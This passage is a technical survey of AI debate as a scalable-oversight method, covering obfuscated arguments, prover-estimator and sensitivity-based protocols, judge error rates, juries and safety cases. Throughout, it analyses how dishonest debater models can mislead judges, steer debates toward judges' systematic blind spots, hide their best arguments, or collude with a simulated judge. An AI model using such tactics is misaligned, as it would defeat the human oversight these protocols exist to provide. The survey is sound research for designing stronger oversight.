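The same halving method can check a long simulation, but only if each state fully determines the next. If the steps involve noise, a dishonest debater can choose the noise so that every step is plausible but the final outcome is extremely improbable. A judge asked whether one step could have happened would correctly say yes, and the verdict would still be wrong. Even perfect leaf judgments do not help if the leaf questions fail to capture what makes the answer wrong.

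### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and experiments with people showed how much this matters. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes a search for rules that would let evaluators who don't know a subject get correct and helpful answers from experts in it. The team had people debate physics problems in front of human judges.

Workers recruited online to judge the debates often ruled badly, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team therefore accepted only people who answered all five questions correctly on a critical-reasoning test and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This kept out careless judges and people who knew too much physics to need the debate.

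The rules also had to change. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and used ambiguous phrases, then chose a meaning later, once they knew which one helped them. The team made debaters commit to explicit lists of claims. It also introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater (or, in the human version, a teammate) who has not seen the later part of the debate.

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. The method is easiest to see in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and argues for both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but nobody who is unsure about A can tell which. She then defends each of them in the same way, using a new statement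 each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false.

Bob may know that F is false, but he can honestly say only that any given step has about a one in a thousand chance of being wrong. A dishonest critic of a long, sound argument can say the same thing, so the judge hears the same exchange in both cases. To tell them apart by checking steps, the judge would have to work through most of the argument with an error rate well below one in a thousand. A judge who errs 1 percent of the time would raise about ten false alarms before reaching the one real flaw.

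Judging the honest arguments from the physics debates was similarly demanding. Barnes and Christiano published two honest argument trees, each with around 30 claims despite being less than half written out. The widest disagreement at a leaf in these trees was between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent. The judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

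Win-or-lose verdicts also fail when the debaters' probabilities differ only slightly. Suppose a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true. The honest debater says 98 percent and the dishonest one says 99.99. The exaggeration will look like the better forecast whenever the claim turns out true, which is 98 percent of the time. The proposed remedy was to score debaters by how much probability they had given to the actual outcome, with heavy penalties for confident mistakes. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, the honest debater scores higher on average, although a judge who sees only one case will usually see the dishonest one win.

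Later papers mostly use factoring to illustrate the problem. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the range of possible factors into intervals, and says that none of them contains a factor. If neither debater can factor the number, both know from the test that she is lying, but neither knows which interval contains a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would work, because an honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than running the test. They saw nothing in the physics arguments that would help an honest debater in a similar way.

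### Writing out every step

Obfuscation depends on summaries that neither debater can check. Alice can't use it if she has to write out every step in a form that a person could judge, because Bob can then go through the steps and find a false one. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that under this rule the honest side needs only slightly more computation than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge checks only the disputed step. They call this doubly-efficient debate because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. However, the whole argument has to be short enough to write down, which may rule out the tasks for which people most want oversight.

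The same paper contains the only one of these proofs that lets the judge's answers vary. Suppose Alice is reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must decide whether to exclude a study for a clear methodological flaw. She states the probability that a human rater would call the study flawed, say three in four. Each debater then supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum determines whether the study counts as flawed in this run. Neither debater can control that sum alone, so a dishonest debater can't choose noise that helps their case, as they could in the 2018 scheme.

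Bob can stop the review at any step and object. The judge then answers that one question many times, and Alice wins if the share of "flawed" answers is close enough to the three quarters she predicted. In this model, disagreement among raters is part of what Alice has to predict and doesn't count as error.

The theorem also tolerates small shifts in the oracle's odds, to an extent that depends on a number K. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if moving the odds of every oracle answer by at most δ moves the chance of a final "yes" by less than Kδ:

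|P(yes with the old odds) − P(yes with the new odds)| < K × (largest shift in any answer's odds).

If K is 2 and a tired judge's probability of saying yes shifts by one percentage point, the final probability shifts by less than two points. But K can be as large as the number of steps in the procedure. If it is that large in a procedure of a thousand steps, a shift of a tenth of a percentage point at every step could reverse the result.

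The judge must answer the disputed question a number of times proportional to K². This is less work than checking every step only if K is smaller than the square root of the number of steps. The constants are also large. In the protocol as written, even K = 1 requires putting one question to the oracle about 20 million times, to test Alice's stated odds to within 1/600. Such constants are often loose, and a version that the authors verified with the proof-checking software Lean uses different ones. Still, the theorem shows only that the number of answers needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument. It doesn't show that a panel of raters could provide that many.

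The theorem also requires every answer to be an independent draw, so in practice each repeat of a question would have to go to a different person. It doesn't protect against a large shift. If 80 percent of raters misunderstand a study's design in the same way, then 80 percent counts as the correct figure in the proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's oracle is likely to be flawed in practice. They leave open whether debate can work if the oracle is wrong on a limited set of questions, chosen either by an adversary or at random.

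### Estimating instead of refuting

Decomposition loses much of its appeal if Alice has to write out every step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) let her summarise again and have Bob estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a subclaim and say whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and the judge settles the last one.

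Suppose Alice has hidden one flaw among q subclaims and doesn't know where it is. Bob can say that each subclaim has a 1/q chance of being false. Alice cannot show that any of his estimates is wrong, because she would have to find the flaw to do so. Bob therefore wins if neither can find the flaw, whereas he lost in the older scheme.

The proof shows that Bob can always compute estimates that Alice cannot fault, on average over many questions, with moderately more work than she does. The extra work is moderate only when each question splits into few subclaims, because Bob's work grows in proportion to 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims. For ten subclaims, that is a factor of about a billion.

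Bob's new role lets him defeat some correct arguments by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. A conclusion that needs a hundred subclaims to be true looks doubtful if each has a 2 percent chance of being false. The theorem therefore protects an honest Alice only if she can find a stable decomposition. A decomposition is ρ-stable if changing each subanswer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of the present authors found and fixed the mistake, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof.

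Alice loses if her argument is correct but unstable. This is the safer way to fail, and the authors think people should distrust any argument that depends delicately on many imprecise judgments. But they define stability by what happens when the subanswers change, and the judge must still answer the final question correctly.

The payoffs indicate how much depends on that answer. Each round is worth ρ times as much as the previous one, and an honest Alice can count on an average payoff of only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, on a scale from −1 to 1, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1/256, or about 0.004. A judge who answers the last question wrongly 1 percent of the time can shift the average payoff by up to 0.01, which is more than Alice can count on. This need not be fatal, because Bob might allow for a known error rate in his estimates, but the proof does not include such errors.

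### Reading less and doing without an opponent

Two papers from 2026 reduce what debate needs in other ways. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, which includes the 23-bit check of a million-step computation, Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the bits that a judge has to read. They prove that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed advice for each input length. For an input of a million bits, the judge needs to read only around 20. Choosing at random which bits to read hardly helps, because if the answer depends on the whole input, a judge who may be wrong a third of the time still has to read nearly as many.

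The bit count measures how much the judge reads, though, not how hard the judgment is. Most of the 23 bits give the address of the disputed step, which software could look up. If a person read all 23 and had a 1 percent chance of misreading each, a justified accusation could fail about 21 percent of the time. The result also goes back to assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open how questions about human values would change the count.

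In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) remove the second debater. They object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which has reason to tell the truth, which may not be realistic. They instead require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that its result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

In one version of the method, a single prover lists every question to the oracle and its answer, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the list so that nobody can alter it later. The prover then shows that the conclusion follows from the list. The judge picks entries at random and answers those questions independently. If a false conclusion requires more than 5 percent of the answers to be wrong, 90 random checks will find a wrong one 99 percent of the time. The number of checks needed is inversely proportional to the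 share of answers that must be wrong, and doesn't depend on the length of the list.

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no single-prover method can do this for every computation. If the conclusion depends on every answer being right, a single false answer could be anywhere in the list, so the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural requirement when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that a few mistakes could reverse doesn't mean much. They suggest creating robustness by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Neither helps much with a mistake that most people make however the question is phrased.

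### Paying for sensitivity

Robustness treats every answer in the list alike. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer measure, which is equivalent to stability in prover-estimator debate. In its protocol, everyone agrees beforehand on an aggregation rule, a number of levels d and a sensitivity limit ρ, and Alice states her answer to the main question.

1. Alice splits the question into subquestions and answers all of them. The aggregation rule, applied to her subanswers, must give the answer she has already stated, or she loses.
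2. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in the subanswers. If the sensitivity exceeds ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one subquestion at random, with probabilities that come out of the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it.
4. They repeat these steps on that subquestion until they have gone down d levels. The judge then answers the leaf question, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

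Bob's calculation in the second step works like this. Call a set of subanswers a block if flipping all of them together would flip the conclusion. Give every subanswer a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in each block add up to at least 1, and make the total weight as small as possible. That smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity:

minimise Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over the subanswers in each block.

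Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the majority decides. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn her conclusion, so Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9. As the number of papers grows, the total for a two-thirds majority approaches 4. If she says that only 50 of the 99 support it, a single mistake overturns the majority, so each supporting paper needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. If all n subclaims must be true, the sensitivity is n.

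Bob then draws one subquestion with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong subanswers must form a block, because correcting them all would flip the conclusion. That block has weight at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob draws a wrong subanswer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at each level below, so after d levels Alice is defending a false leaf claim with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ, unless she has already lost by breaking a rule.

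| How the subclaims support the conclusion | Sensitivity | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one run with three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decides, two-thirds support it | about 4 | 1 in 64 |
| Majority decides, 50 of 99 support it | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 |

Bob never has to know which subclaim is false, so Alice gains nothing from an obfuscated argument, and she loses under the second rule if the argument is too sensitive. The guarantee also holds for each question, whereas in prover-estimator debate it holds only on average. Honest play is the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. The protocol is still demanding for Alice, who must find a tree of low sensitivity and be able to answer every subquestion she writes down.

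Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do much better. Suppose that every split in a tree with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ and that all the leaf questions differ. A checker who can see the whole tree, has an honest Bob's help, and wants to be right with probability 1 − ε whether the claim is true or false must ask the oracle at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4, three levels and 99 percent certainty, that is at least 63 questions. The only ways to reduce this number are to find a less sensitive argument or to assume something about how the judge thinks.

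### A judge who errs one time in a hundred

The theorem takes the judge's answer at a leaf as the truth. This report uses the theorem to calculate what happens in the three-level case with ρ = 4 when the judge sometimes makes mistakes. This calculation does not appear in the paper.

With a perfect judge, each run exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/64, so a false claim survives 293 runs at most (63/64)²⁹³ of the time, or just under 1 percent. An honest Alice wins every run, so the overseer can treat a single loss as proof that her claim is false. By comparison, a tree that splits every question into 99 has nearly a million leaves after three levels.

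If the judge gives the wrong answer at random 1 percent of the time, an honest Alice loses 1 percent of runs even though she brings the judge a true claim in every run. Her chance of losing at least one of 293 runs is 1 − 0.99²⁹³, or 94.7 percent. A rule that catches 99 percent of lies with a perfect judge would therefore also reject about 95 percent of honest debaters with this one. The method of Chen and colleagues has the same weakness if the judge rejects a list at the first mismatch. With a 1 percent error rate, the 90 checks would reject a fully accurate list about 60 percent of the time.

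This happens even though the argument itself is robust. If the judge answered every leaf question in the tree, scattered errors in 1 percent of the answers would almost never change the verdict, because a quarter of the supporting answers would have to be wrong at once. That protection is lost because, to save work, the judge answers only one leaf question in each run.

The overseer could compare how often Alice loses instead of convicting her at the first loss. An honest Alice loses 1 percent of runs. A lying Alice who hides her falsehoods as well as the rules allow reaches the judge with a false claim in 1 run out of 64, and the judge rejects it 99 percent of the time. In the other 63 she has a true claim, which the judge wrongly rejects 1 percent of the time. Her total loss rate is

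(1/64 × 0.99) + (63/64 × 0.01) = 2.53 percent.

Telling a 1 percent loss rate from a 2.53 percent one takes roughly 1,500 runs, five times as many as it would if the judge made no errors. Over that many runs, an honest Alice would lose about 15 times and a lying one about 38. An overseer who concludes that Alice is lying if she loses 25 or more times would be wrong only about 1 percent of the time, whether she is honest or lying. The overseer also has to know the judge's error rate fairly accurately, because an honest Alice facing a judge who errs 2.5 percent of the time would lose about as often as a lying Alice facing this judge.

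A repair that requires fewer judgments is to repeat the question only when Alice loses. The overseer asks up to twice more and counts the loss only if all three answers go against her. About 300 runs are then enough to catch a lie 99 percent of the time, with roughly a dozen repeat questions, and the chance of wrongly finding that an honest Alice lied falls to 0.03 percent. This works only if the repeated answers are independent, so they should come from people who don't know about the first ruling.

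Neither repair works against systematic errors, and comparing loss rates can even favour a dishonest debater. Alice chooses the subquestions, so a dishonest Alice never loses if she can make only false leaf claims that the judge always accepts and true ones that are easy to judge. An honest Alice who runs into the judge's blind spots 1 percent of the time has a worse record.

The theorem still holds here, but its guarantee is less useful. Because the oracle's answers define the truth, the protocol determines what would follow from all of the judge's answers, including the wrong ones. A debater who knows where the judge is wrong does best by giving the judge's answer at those leaves instead of the correct one. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this does not harm the main verdict as long as the affected leaves make up less than 1/64 of those that Bob might draw. Beyond that point, the judge's mistakes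 may let a false claim win. A protocol meant for a systematically wrong judge needs a different definition of the truth.

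## Theory of systematic errors that a debater can seek out

If the facts rather than the judge's answers define the truth, an overseer has to ask how often the judge gets the facts wrong. The average error rate is a poor measure of this risk when a debater can choose which question reaches the judge. Suppose a debate about the drug report could end at any of a million leaf questions, and the judge reliably gets 1,000 of them wrong. The judge is right 99.9 percent of the time on questions picked at random, but a dishonest debater who knows one of the 1,000 and can steer the debate to it wins every time. Training that removes 990 of the judge's errors cuts the average error rate a hundredfold, but a debater who can steer the debate to one of the other ten still wins.

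Reliability therefore depends on the worst question that a debater can find and reach. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), a talk by a cognitive scientist at AISI, Voudouris sketched an analysis in which debaters steer arguments towards the judge's cognitive blind spots. Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata also wrote a paper on the problem, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, that paper shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. It also argues that a judge must be reliable in the worst case over "adversarially reachable claims", the claims an opponent can bring the debate to.

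### Keeping questions small enough to be safe

Paul Christiano had raised a similar problem in 2016 under the name security amplification. In *Universality and security amplification*, he defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively, such as a clever argument that persuades someone to sabotage the work. Reliability amplification can't help here, because ten copies of a person who read the same argument will all be persuaded. Security amplification tries to combine agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

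Christiano proposed that nobody see the whole input. Suppose a person behaves erratically after reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". If a separate copy of that person reads each word, and other copies work only with descriptions of what the words mean, the group can understand the phrase without any member reading all of it. Arguments are harder to make safe this way, because someone eventually has to decide whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

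To say when splitting makes questions safer, Christiano defined the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the probability that a person picking questions at random, by some harmless method, would come up with Q. A question that turns up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits. The hope is that the simplest attack on a person is more complex than the simplest questions the group needs to ask. The group could then break every complicated input into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

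Half the time, the imagined person picks a question by first picking a larger one and then taking one of its subquestions. Subquestions that many larger questions share are therefore picked often, so they count as simple. For example, "When did this happen?" helps answer both whether an event caused the Great Depression and whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each question has 16 subquestions, a subquestion is simpler than the larger question as long as nobody who sees the subquestion could guess the larger one with a probability above 1 in 32. This means the subquestion must leave out about five bits of information about which larger question it came from.

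Christiano also guessed how complex the simplest attack on a careful, well-briefed person might be. One person writing a query every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. He suspected that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling does, so a red team could test the equivalent of 100 million random queries. He felt "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) would contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), but he did not know where between the two attacks would begin.

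These figures are less reassuring for debate than they look, because Christiano counted random draws, while training rewards a debater for every partial success in misleading the judge. A debater that learns from partial successes could find a 60-bit attack in far fewer than 2⁶⁰ attempts. Christiano was sure that this definition of complexity was not the right one and expected that a better one could be found.

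Limiting overseers to small questions also makes them less competent. Someone who speaks French and English usually cannot explain how they translate a sentence, and has to read the whole sentence to do it. If no translator may see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse. After enough rounds of splitting, the group may no longer know French and can only recommend a dictionary. Christiano called the result an "impoverished overseer", able to respond to only the billion most common queries. He would accept this if large groups of such overseers could still work out anything they needed by reasoning, using outside sources for the missing knowledge, but he didn't know whether they could. He later added that his method of splitting inputs could not work on its own.

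In the drug example, a person who compares one sentence with one table can't be swayed by persuasive writing in the other 399 pages, but also can't notice that "fainting" means loss of consciousness in the table and includes dizzy spells in the summary. Buhl and colleagues' safety case lists the danger that a debater may define a term differently in different subclaims, which judges who see only the leaf questions may miss. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate does not.

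A group can go wrong even when every member answers sensibly. In one of Christiano's examples, the group asks what the user wants, gets a description of the user's values, and then asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Each question is harmless on its own, but together they make the group optimise for a description of the user's values that may be mistaken.

### How a limited hearing favours one side

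*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a simple model called feature debate to show that a judge who hears too little can reach the wrong verdict without making a mistake. The world in this model is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the right answer to a question depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. They have no reason to lie about a feature, because the judge can check one. The judge knows how likely each possible world is, updates perfectly on what the debaters reveal, and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief.

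Kovařík and Carey measured a debate by its largest possible error, meaning the greatest distance between the winning answer and the truth in any possible world when both debaters play optimally. If the answer depends on at most N features, this error is zero, because an honest debater can reveal all of them alone. With one more relevant feature, the error can be as large as the scale allows.

Suppose the drug is safe only if all four trials were sound, and each debater gets three turns. The honest debater shows that three were sound, and the opponent avoids discussing the fourth. A judge who thinks sound trials are rare will still believe the claim is almost certainly false, although it is true. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side has much more to prove.

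On other questions, the judge keeps changing their answer. If the answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features equal 1, a single missing feature can reverse it. When 1s are rare, the judge confidently expects no more of them, so each time another appears, they switch to the opposite answer with equal confidence. A dishonest debater can also stall by revealing a problem that looks fatal but has an obscure solution. The honest debater then has to use one or more turns to explain the solution, and the judge may lose patience before the honest debater returns to the main point.

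An overseer can detect some of these failures without knowing the right answer by swapping the order in which the debaters speak and comparing the judge's final beliefs. Kovařík and Carey proved that the error is at least half the gap between those beliefs, so a large gap means a large error. But the judge can be wrong even when the gap is small. In the example of the four trials, the judge wrongly rejects the claim whoever speaks first.

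Debate does much better in this model when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of buying a car. On a logarithmic scale of odds, each piece adds or subtracts a fixed amount:

final log-odds = starting log-odds + evidence for − evidence against.

Both debaters use their strongest evidence first. The judge's remaining error is the difference between the evidence the two sides have left unused, and it shrinks as they run out of strong evidence.

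Kovařík and Carey left biased judges to future work, although they warned that such a judge might make the behaviour in their worst cases the norm. Adding a bias to the favourable case shows why. Suppose each honest fact doubles the odds of the true answer. Of a thousand irrelevant facts, the judge wrongly treats ten as if each tripled the odds of the false answer, perhaps because they mention a famous hospital. An irrelevant fact picked at random would almost never mislead this judge, but a dishonest debater can choose from the ten that do. If each debater gets five turns, the honest one multiplies the odds of the true answer by 32, and the dishonest one multiplies the odds of the false answer by 243. A judge who began undecided ends up 88 percent confident in the false answer. Giving the debaters more time makes the error worse, since with ten turns each that confidence rises to 98 percent.

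Debaters in this model can only reveal facts. In a real debate, the honest side could also argue that the hospital's fame is irrelevant, which would help if the judge agreed.

### Letting one debater overwrite the judge

In 2025 Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a protocol that tolerates systematic errors on unknown questions. He starts from a debate procedure that would be safe if the judge made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. He then assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of possible questions, weighted by a probability distribution μ, without assuming which ones.

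Alice argues for a claim, and Bob tries to refute her.

1. Bob chooses a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of all questions, as measured by μ.
2. Alice and Bob debate as usual.
3. If a question that comes up for judgment is in Bob's set, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. On all other questions, the judge's answer stands.

Giving a debater this power protects against a false claim that relies on the judge's errors. Those errors make up at most a fraction ε of the questions, so Bob can choose exactly that set and write in the correct answers, even if the overseer doesn't know where the errors are. The debate then runs as though the judge were perfect, and Alice loses.

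Bob can also write in wrong answers, so honest arguments have to withstand his errors too. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that withstands any errors on a fraction ε of the questions. Suppose there are 10,000 equally weighted questions and ε is 1 percent, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. He can defeat a case that depends on a chain of 20 facts by overwriting just one of them. But if Alice's case depends on the majority of 300 hospital records, all in her favour, she still wins after he turns 100 against her. Chen and colleagues require a similar robustness, but they count errors among the answers a prover has listed, while Irving counts them among all the questions that μ covers.

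### Which questions should count?

Irving acknowledged that the protocol is misleading until someone specifies μ, which could be the natural distribution of questions that people normally answer or the distribution of leaf questions that trained debaters produce. The two may be very different. If debaters in the opening example steer 90 percent of their debates to the 1,000 questions the judge gets wrong, the judge errs in 90 percent of debates despite erring on only 0.1 percent of ordinary questions. Irving concluded that a low error rate on natural questions does not by itself make debate safe.

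Each choice of μ makes the protocol hard to use. Under the natural distribution, the strange questions that debaters favour may have so little probability that Bob can overwrite nearly all of them and defeat almost any argument. Under the distribution that debate produces, Bob's allowance fits the questions that matter, but the assumption about the judge becomes much stronger because clever debaters have chosen which questions to contest. An overseer can observe this distribution by running the trained debaters, but it changes as training continues, so earlier measurements of the error rate may no longer hold.

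Bob also cannot write his set down in practice, because if questions are 1,000 bits long, he would have to mark each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible questions as in or out. Irving's solution borrows from the cross-examination that Barnes and colleagues used. After the main question is known, the overseer saves a snapshot of Bob, which Irving calls Cliff. Whenever a question reaches the judge, the overseer asks Cliff whether it belongs to the set, then resets Cliff so that later answers can't depend on earlier ones. Alice and the live Bob can both predict what Cliff will say.

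The overseer checks that Cliff keeps to the limit by drawing questions from μ and counting how many he claims. If ε is 1 percent, Cliff claims about 10 out of 1,000 questions when he obeys the limit and about 50 when he takes 5 percent. This check requires no human judgment, since only Cliff answers.

Cliff still has to work out most of Bob's strategy before the debate begins, which could be very hard. Irving suggested adding to the set gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he did not know how, because different branches can lead to some of the same questions. When the debaters have limited computing power, the guarantee can cover only sets of errors that they can describe efficiently. Irving suspected that some useful result would still hold under this restriction, but he was not confident.

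Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI alignment, asked how anyone could choose ε. Experiments can measure a judge's error rate only where someone knows the right answers, and people mostly want human judgment for questions where nobody does. Irving replied that larger teams with more expertise and time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison, provided that μ is known, which is hard. Such a comparison would reveal errors that come from haste or ignorance but miss errors that the experts share with the judge.

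Irving's other suggestion was that developers raise ε until the system stops making progress on a task such as AI safety research, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing". It gives the largest safety margin that still lets the system make progress, but the judge's true error rate could be higher than the chosen ε.

Wei Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive Bob's overwriting. Suppose the judge were an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate were about one program. Programs relevant to that one are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could overwrite every answer that might help Alice. She would lose unless she could settle the matter without the oracle. Similarly, questions about one blood-pressure drug are far less than 1 percent of everything people judge. If the error rate is measured over all those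 judgments, Bob can overwrite every answer about the drug.

Wei Dai's objection depends on Bob choosing his set after seeing the main question, as he does in Irving's snapshot version. Making him choose earlier would help Alice but weaken the protection, because systematic errors tend to cluster. A judge with a mistaken belief about blood pressure will get many questions about this drug wrong and few about anything else. Counting only questions about the drug would limit Bob to a fraction of those questions, but the overseer would then have to assume that the judge is mostly right about the drug.

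Knowing more about how people err could reduce the overhead. Irving's assumption limits only the number of errors. Li and colleagues note that their lower bounds apply only when human judgment is a black box, and that relaxing this assumption in another way could lead to better protocols. For instance, if psychologists could show that judges err mainly on questions about small probabilities, a protocol could avoid asking them those questions and leave the others unchanged.

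### Juries and shared blind spots

Voudouris proposes another partial remedy, debate-by-jury, which uses several people as the judge. It helps when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but when jurors share a bias, combining their votes can amplify it.

A standard formula from statistics shows how quickly correlation uses up the benefit of extra jurors. Let each of n jurors be equally error-prone, let σ² be the variance of each one's error, and let r be the correlation between any two jurors' errors. The variance of their average error is

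σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

For m fully independent jurors it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent jurors to which the panel is equivalent:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Seven jurors with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 7/2.8, or 2.5. However many more the overseer recruits, the number never exceeds 1/r.

| Jurors | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.3 | Worth at r = 0.6 |
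|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 25 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Judges who never talk to each other will still make correlated errors if some questions mislead nearly everyone. Suppose seven judges have the error rates from the earlier voting example, 80 percent on a misleading tenth of the questions and about 2 percent on the rest. Even if they vote independently on every question, the correlation between their errors across all questions is about 0.6, which makes the seven equivalent to one and a half independent judges.

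The formula describes averages, so it understates what a debater can do with such a jury. On the misleading questions, a majority vote raises the error rate from 80 to 97 percent, so a debater who can steer the debate to these questions does better against the jury than against one person. Adding jurors makes the verdict more consistent, even when it is wrong. If each juror gets a question wrong 90 percent of the time, a majority of seven independent voters gets it wrong 99.7 percent of the time.

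Requiring all seven jurors to accept a claim would lower the chance of accepting a false claim in that last case from 99.7 percent to 48 percent. But it would also reject 52 percent of true claims on questions where each juror is right 90 percent of the time.

Juries are most useful against blind spots that differ from person to person. Suppose each juror always errs on their own random tenth of the questions. A debater can use any question in that tenth against a single known judge, but against seven known jurors needs one that fools at least four, and only about one question in 367 does. On Christiano's scale, the difficulty of the attack rises from 3.3 bits to 8.5, which is an improvement but would not stop a debater who searches persistently.

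Drawing the jurors at random from a large population after the debaters have finished would be better. About a tenth of the people who might serve would then misjudge any given question, so no choice of question gives the debater more than a 0.27 percent chance of winning over the majority. This removes the advantage of knowing an individual juror's quirks, but it doesn't prevent errors that most of the population makes.

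In its agenda, AISI suggests other ways to use a panel, such as giving more weight to confident answers or to people whose confidence has matched their accuracy in the past. Weighting by confidence helps if jurors are less confident when they are wrong. But a debater rewarded for winning has reason to look for questions on which people are confident but wrong. AISI also asks whether raters do better if they discuss a question first. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave similar design questions open, including how diverse a jury needs to be and whether it should mix people with AI models.

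Correlation can weaken the evidence in a debate as well as the jury. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can make an argument stable by taking a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence for each subclaim, but they admit that this independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles". A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, examines this problem, though its author does not work on debate protocols and no one who does had checked the analysis. The basic worry is sound whatever the details, because seemingly separate pieces of evidence can all contain the same mistake, like the ten papers with one shared assumption.

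### Human input in a safety case

To rely on debate, a developer would have to show that the judge's systematic errors are small enough. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketch what this would involve for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They compare debate with an ideal procedure in which a judge assesses every path through all possible arguments and counterarguments. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true. Errors by the human judge threaten the second claim, because even a perfect debate protocol would reproduce them.

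The sketch sets random errors aside because they should average out during training. It calls for a bound on the systematic error of the human judgments relative to reality, and another on the systematic error of the AI model that simulates those judgments. If people are wrong on 2 percent of questions and the simulation differs from them on another 3 percent, the simulation may be wrong on up to 5 percent. Debaters trained against it can look for both kinds of error.

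Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to look for systematic errors in human judges. In mathematics, developers could compare the judges' verdicts with known answers, but good results there might not carry over to questions that nobody can check. For those questions, developers could test whether judges fall for known biases, though this would miss unknown ones. Nobody has established how low the systematic error needs to be. The simulated judge might also deliberately misrepresent human judgment, perhaps in collusion with the model in training. Buhl and colleagues propose tests to show that it is incapable of such deception, but they are unsure that this argument would work for a capable enough judge.

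Other parts of the safety case depend on the quality of this input. The developer needs assurance that training has explored every strategy that could earn a high reward, since a model might otherwise hide its best arguments. Buhl and colleagues note that if the reward is bad, more exploration does not necessarily lead to better outcomes. If the judge has blind spots, a debater would also find them through thorough exploration.

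Repeated checking has a similar weakness. Under the sketch, a research paper written by the agent must pass every one of several debates before the developer uses it. If a bad paper had an independent 10 percent chance of passing each debate, five debates would let through only one bad paper in 100,000. But if 10 percent of bad papers contain a flaw that the judge can never see, those papers will pass all five.

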